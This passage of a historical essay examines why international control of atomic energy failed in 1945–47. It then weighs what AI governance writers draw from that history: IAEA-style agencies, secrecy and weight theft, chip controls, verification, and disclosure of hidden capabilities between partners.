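Holloway puts the most weight on Stalin's determination to have a bomb. Craig and Radchenko also doubt that Stalin would have accepted international control, and they think growing distrust made it harder to design a transition to it that was safe for both countries. They do not see Truman as the main obstacle. In a passage that Zaidi and Dafoe quote, they argue that Truman began his presidency more willing to cooperate with Moscow than Roosevelt had been at the end of his.

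Herken pays more attention to American illusions, especially the beliefs that the bomb was a "winning weapon" and that the United States had an atomic secret it could keep. Bernstein argues that in 1946 American scientists put far more effort into securing civilian control of atomic energy at home than into examining their government's plans for international control, so those plans got less scrutiny than they needed. Wu thinks the American negotiators relied too heavily on a technical plan and paid too little attention to what the Soviets required.

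Much of this disagreement disappears once we separate the American offer from the Soviet response. Herken, Bernstein and Wu mostly help to explain why the United States made the offer it did, while Holloway explains why Stalin would probably have refused a better one.

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than one sufficient cause. They conclude that clearer and better-informed policymaking would probably not have produced an agreement. This is persuasive, but the causes were not equally strong. Stalin's determination and the conflict over access were each probably enough to prevent an agreement. The quarrel over stages made agreement harder, but a better schedule might have resolved it. The spy cases look like the least important of the five causes.

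All these judgments depend on a very uneven record. Historians can follow the American debate through diaries, committee minutes and letters between cabinet members. On the Soviet side, the newly published cables mostly cover three months of 1946. In them Stalin edits proposals but does not discuss whether he would ever trade his bomb programme for an agreement. Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge that they concentrated on the United States because there was little work on the Soviet Union. American mistakes are therefore easier to find than Soviet ones, which makes it easier to wrongly blame them for the failure of the talks.

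### Could it have gone differently?

If Stalin's allies had told him about the project in 1944, as Bohr suggested, he would have heard from them before he committed the Soviet Union to a crash programme. They would have given away little, because he already knew that the project existed, and he would have learned that they were willing to discuss it with him. That might have improved the first postwar talks, but it would not have made foreign inspectors any less dangerous to his government. The approach might also have led him to take the bomb seriously a year earlier than he did.

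The United States could, as a second possibility, have offered the Acheson–Lilienthal plan unchanged, but the Soviet Union would probably have rejected it. The Nuclear Museum's introduction to the letter in Acheson's *Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946) calls the report an opportunity to avoid a nuclear arms race, then describes how Baruch amended it and the Soviets rejected the result. This makes the original sound more acceptable to Moscow than it was. Like Baruch's version, it put control of uranium first and set no date for an end to American bomb production. Unlike his version, it left the Soviet Union no uranium mines of its own. The Soviet government was also unlikely to accept the plan's permanent foreign managers in 1946, since it would not accept even permanent inspectors in 1947.

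Leaving out Baruch's demand on the veto would still have helped the Americans because, as Bechhoefer argued, Gromyko would have had to explain sooner what inspection his government would allow.

A halt to American bomb production was the most practical of the three. Stimson had proposed one in September 1945, on condition that Britain and the Soviet Union stopped too. At the production rate of 1946–47, a year's halt would have meant about four fewer bombs, and the plants could have started again if the talks failed. It would have answered *Pravda*'s best question and put Stalin under more pressure to make a serious offer. But Moscow could not have verified a halt unless the United States opened its plants to inspectors. Baruch's aide Franklin Lindsay doubted that even a halt would persuade Moscow to accept inspection, but the United States could have found out without giving up much.

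Zaidi and Dafoe think only much larger changes could have produced an agreement, such as equal military strength or far less conflict between the United States and the Soviet Union in Europe and Asia. They also cite the historian Vladislav Zubok's speculation that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating to the United States. Stalin died in March 1953, and his successors inherited a working bomb. They eventually joined the negotiations that created the International Atomic Energy Agency, but they kept the bomb.

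## What writers on artificial intelligence take from the episode

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear plants but lacks the powers planned for the Atomic Development Authority, which would have owned the world's uranium and run its enrichment. Even so, the IAEA has become the usual model for people who want an international body for artificial intelligence. In spring 2023 three founders of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, proposed an IAEA for "superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, soon backed the idea, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

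Other writers have looked at the years before the agency existed. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works on possible lessons for AI from nuclear history. Only a few concentrate on the 1940s.

### Bold plans and the people behind them

Zaidi and Dafoe begin with the encouraging lesson that proposals normally seen as naive can become official policy if a new technology is spectacular enough and people feel that international politics is in crisis. Ten months after Hiroshima, for example, the United States formally offered to put its bomb plants under an international body. Hatz thinks the precedent is useful because it makes equally ambitious ideas about AI respectable enough to discuss.

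But a government gives up little by making a proposal. Truman never had to name a date for ending bomb production, and Zaidi and Dafoe think he had lost interest in control by the middle of 1946, about when Baruch presented the plan. They also warn that officials who care mainly about national power may support control for other reasons. Byrnes set up Acheson's committee partly to stop Congress or another department from taking over atomic policy. A government's endorsement of international control for AI would therefore be weak evidence that it was willing to make sacrifices for it.

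Writers disagree about how much scientists achieved. Zaidi and Dafoe think technical experts can shape policy if they are politically astute. Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis argue that Szilard and other Manhattan Project scientists failed to influence decisions about the bomb. In *Linkpost*, a review of Burja and Lerangis's report, Langosco (2022) accepts that anyone seeking influence needs to understand the institutions involved, but is less convinced by their stronger claim that only decision-makers can reliably affect decisions.

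The record partly supports both views. Bohr, Szilard and the Chicago scientists argued from outside the government's inner circle and changed very little. Oppenheimer had more influence because he worked for a committee that Byrnes had appointed, though Baruch could still rewrite the plan of Oppenheimer's group.

### Secrecy and leaks

Zaidi and Dafoe argue that secrecy damaged the American government's own thinking. In January 1946 military planners drew up a plan to attack 17 Soviet cities that called for 98 atomic bombs and another 98 in reserve. The stockpile never exceeded nine bombs that year. Groves could also win arguments about how long the monopoly would last because part of his evidence, the effort to buy up uranium, was secret.

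They go too far in saying that Groves prevented reasoned debate and that secrecy rules stifled Bush and Conant in late 1944 and early 1945. Both men gave Stimson their much shorter estimate in writing, and the Interim Committee heard similar estimates from industrialists. The criticism applies better to Congress and the public, who heard Groves's forecasts and could not check them.

Secrecy can also help cooperation. Zaidi and Dafoe mention Richard Nixon's approach to China, where secrecy protected leaders from a public that might have punished them for making an offer. The private approach to Moscow that Stimson wanted in September 1945 might have been another such case.

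A 2015 study by Grace, as Hatz reports it, found that Szilard's campaign to have physicists keep dangerous results secret had limited or ambiguous success. That seems right, since the secrecy hindered German work on graphite but also helped Georgy Flerov work out what the Americans were doing. If leading AI companies suddenly stopped publishing on a promising method, a specialist could work out what they were doing in the same way.

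By Hatz's account, Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, uses the example of the atomic spies to argue against leaving AI safety research until just before powerful systems arrive. He argues that even a project as well guarded as Los Alamos would leak its key ideas, so rivals would be close behind and the leader would have very little time for safety work.

Ord is right about the leak, but even with the stolen design, Beria needed four more years to find uranium and build reactors. The bomb's history supports Ord's conclusion only if an AI rival could use stolen ideas much faster than Beria could.

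That may well be true of a rival that already has enough computers. A thief might also copy a trained model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Weights are closer to a finished bomb than to a drawing of one, because the thief can run the model without training it again.

### Plans that keep one country ahead

Boudreaux and colleagues concluded in 2025 that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. According to Hatz, they infer that rivals will not regard an AI agreement as fair if it locks in one country's technological lead.

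Molotov did make this complaint in public, and the vague American timetable gave him good grounds for it. But the plan would eventually have ended the American monopoly. Stalin would probably have refused even a fairer plan, so fair terms may be necessary for an agreement but not sufficient.

Boudreaux and colleagues contrast the plan with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which they consider relatively successful. They think the treaty became possible only after the two superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb. Like the 1946 plan, the treaty preserved an existing lead, since it recognized five nuclear powers and required all its other members to do without nuclear weapons. But this time Moscow was among the countries favoured. By that reasoning, an AI agreement that protected a joint American and Chinese lead would be easier to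 reach than one that protected an American lead alone, though it would be no fairer to anyone else.

A country or company with a large enough lead in AI might not seek an agreement at all. In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) list domination by a single leader as one of four ways the military use of advanced AI might come under control. They suggest that the United States could have attempted such domination during its atomic monopoly, and they see no reason to expect the same restraint from whoever develops the most powerful AI.

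The atomic monopoly gave the United States less military power than this suggests. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that it had few bombs, that its planners had great difficulty choosing targets, and that the Red Army could have occupied much of Europe in response. Many officials were also so confident in their lead that they saw no need for a preventive attack. (The claim that Truman considered one in 1953, after the first Soviet hydrogen bomb test, cannot be right, because he had left office that January.) A leader in AI might face fewer practical limits, since copying a trained model takes far less time than producing the six kilograms of plutonium for another bomb.

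The same history poses a problem for a 2025 proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues. As Hatz describes it, countries could deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to attack the data centres and other equipment needed for it. To carry out such a threat, a government has to know where its rival's project is and how far it has got. In the summer of 1949, the CIA did not know that the first Soviet test was only weeks away.

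Some writers use the bomb to argue against slowing AI development. The essay *reflections on making the atomic bomb* argues that a pause would probably make little difference in the long run and might let several countries or companies reach the same abilities at the same time. It argues by comparison that without the Manhattan Project, the bomb would have come some years later, probably in several countries at once. Several governments knew that a bomb was possible, but the German project was nowhere near one, and Stalin began his crash programme only after Hiroshima, so the American success sped up the Soviet bomb.

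### Reviving international ownership

Emery-Xu and colleagues want governments to reconsider the central idea of the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, an international monopoly of the most dangerous work. They compare it with two other arrangements that states could agree on:

- **Non-proliferation with norms of use:** the countries that have the technology limit its spread and agree on how to use it.
- **Intrusive monitoring:** states or an international body supervise AI development everywhere.
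- **International monopoly:** a single organization controls the most advanced systems.

They think only non-proliferation has a strong precedent among powerful military technologies. They know of no clear case in which major powers restricted the development of such a technology without a ready substitute. A monopoly would need less invasive monitoring than a general system of inspection, but it might erode national sovereignty. They conclude it is too soon to say which arrangement is most feasible.

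An AI monopoly could apply the 1946 consultants' "red light" rule to large training projects, making any such project outside the monopoly illegal, whatever its purpose. But the rule would help only at sites inspectors could find, and searching for undeclared data centres would be as politically difficult as searching for secret atomic plants.

The consultants' plan to spread the Authority's plants among several countries relied on everyone noticing if a government seized one. But a government that secretly copied an AI system's weights from an international site would leave the original in place, so the theft might go unnoticed. Spreading copies among more countries would also give thieves more places to try.

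Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, cite the Authority more modestly, as one precedent for a partnership between governments and companies that would give poorer countries access to advanced AI. They worry that the partnership could not distribute useful systems widely if those systems also had military uses.

The Authority was supposed to use denatured fuel to solve a similar problem. A rough AI counterpart would be a model whose developers had removed or blocked its dangerous abilities, though Ho and colleagues do not propose this. Denaturing turned out to be less reliable than the public was first led to believe, so a safeguard on a model would need close scrutiny before an agreement relied on it.

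### Where the comparison is weakest

Zaidi and Dafoe give their own list of ways in which AI, as they saw it in 2021, differs from early nuclear technology.

| | Nuclear technology in the 1940s | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Governments | Mostly private companies |
| Knowledge | Secret, apart from the basic science | International, widely held and public |
| Economic use | Uncertain, and confined to a few sites | Already important in many industries |
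| Danger | Easy to understand | Subtle, and often dependent on theory |
| Accidents | Easier to manage | Harder to manage, because the systems adapt |
| Verification | Easier to observe tests and control supplies | Harder |
| Military value | Levels off once a country can retaliate after any attack | No obvious limit |

Chesterman (2025), in *Silicon Sovereigns*, thinks the division between public and private power may matter more than the one between East and West. By 2022 companies were releasing all but three of the dozens of important AI models that Stanford University tracked. He argues that the United Nations is badly suited to dealing with companies because its members are states, which often oppose giving companies a direct role. The General Assembly's first resolution on AI, passed in March 2024, could only encourage private companies to obey the law.

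Companies were also involved in the 1940s. DuPont built Hanford, and mining executives helped persuade Baruch to leave some mines outside the Authority's ownership. But they were working for a government that owned the plants and the bombs, so Truman could offer to give them up. A president would have to take control of a company's AI models before offering to give them up.

Chesterman also sees no political appetite for an AI agency as elaborate as the IAEA. The Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in September 2024, requested a proposal for a coordinating office but did not mention an agency like the IAEA. The Carnegie Endowment likewise expects several overlapping institutions to emerge.

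Sceptics often point out that AI has no counterpart to uranium. Chesterman contrasts nuclear energy, which depends on specific, unevenly distributed materials, with AI, which is broad and hard to contain. This is true, but even in 1946 restricting uranium ore was a poor way to control nuclear energy, as the Soviet discoveries of ore in Germany showed.

Factories were much harder to replace than ore, and advanced computer chips are more like the factories. Emery-Xu and colleagues identify several points in the AI supply chain that governments could control. Hatz reports a similar argument by Sastry and colleagues, who add that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material and that controlling chips cannot stop a released model from spreading.

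Chips have another weakness as a means of control. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a given level falls about tenfold every two years, whereas the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb did not shrink nearly so fast. At the estimated rate, a training run that costs $100 million would cost $10 million after two years and $100,000 after six. A rule based on cost would catch the first developer to reach a dangerous ability but miss later ones, unless governments kept lowering the limit.

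AI and nuclear weapons differ less in how hard they are to verify if we compare AI with the nuclear problem of 1946 rather than that of the later Cold War. Nuclear tests and missile bases are visible only after a country has gone a long way towards a weapon. By Hatz's account, Baker argued in 2023 that verifying an AI treaty could become about as manageable as nuclear verification if governments concentrated on chips and developed the methods early. History supports at least the advice to start early, since the instruments that later made nuclear inspection easier did not exist when Baruch and Gromyko needed them.

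Emery-Xu and colleagues raise the harder objection that an inspector who learns how a cyber weapon works may make it useless, whereas counting a country's explosives doesn't make them less useful. Inspecting cyber weapons would therefore be even more dangerous to the inspected country than inspection in 1946.

Many critics in Hatz's review also say that governments agree less about the risks of AI than they did about the bomb after Hiroshima. But the agreement after Hiroshima was shallow, since neither Stalin nor many American officials greatly feared an arms race. A visible AI disaster might start negotiations without making them succeed.

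Hatz replies to the sceptics that an analogy between very different cases can still be useful, because it is worth knowing that a policy that worked for nuclear weapons would fail for AI. That is fair, but the evidence for that conclusion has to come mostly from AI. The safest way to use a single case is the one Zaidi and Dafoe recommend, which is to pay more attention to how officials formed their beliefs than to the outcome of the 1946 talks, which one large shock might have changed.

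### Hidden capabilities among partners

The wartime alliance also raises the question of what happens when one ally hides a decisive capability, another secretly knows about it, and each misjudges what the other knows. The applications to AI below are inferences from the atomic history, not findings of the works discussed above.

By July 1945 American leaders knew that Soviet spies had targeted the project, but not that Stalin's agents had a description of the bomb. When Truman mentioned a new weapon at Potsdam, Stalin could compare the remark with his agents' reports and see how much Truman had left out. A partial disclosure can therefore become a test of the speaker's honesty, without the speaker realizing it, if the partner already knows the rest. It is unknown whether Stalin took it that way.

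Both governments also had reasons to keep up the pretence. Each knew something about the other's secret, but they could not negotiate about it until one of them raised it openly.

Better information about what Stalin knew might not have settled whether to tell him. Suppose, with invented numbers, that telling a partner who does not know the secret loses 10 points, because it gives away a useful warning, and telling one who already knows gains 4 points in trust. If *q* is the chance that the partner knows, the expected gain from telling is 4*q* − 10(1 − *q*) = 14*q* − 10, so telling is worthwhile when *q* is above about 0.71. Bohr's case for telling Stalin was strong by this measure, because *q* was high.

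Suppose telling the partner also leads to a demand for a share in the project, which takes away another 6 points. The expected gain becomes 14*q* − 16, which is negative even when *q* is 1. Byrnes could then oppose disclosure while accepting that Stalin already knew. The disagreement would be about how much harm the demand would do and how much trust an early approach could win.

Allied governments could face the same choice over an advanced AI system. Hiroshima publicly ended the pretence about the bomb, but a government could use AI for intelligence or cyber operations without announcing it, so its allies might go on suspecting a secret advantage for years. They might also know about a system without grasping its importance, as Stalin seems to have done with the bomb until Hiroshima.

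A company with an unreleased model is in a similar position if it has agreed to cooperate with competitors on safety. Employees who change jobs may have told the competitors roughly what the model can do, while the company still thinks it has a secret to trade. A vague announcement would then win little trust. The company could instead let an independent evaluator test the model and report its dangerous abilities without revealing how it works. A government can also require all the companies to disclose the same things at the same time, which no authority could require of Truman and Stalin.

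The case is least useful for understanding cooperation between AI systems. Two copies of the same model start with the same abilities, so one could have a hidden advantage only through extra tools, information or computing power. Different models would be more like wartime allies, since each might have abilities that the other could not observe. But while nobody could test Stalin repeatedly under controlled conditions, developers can test their models this way and share the results.
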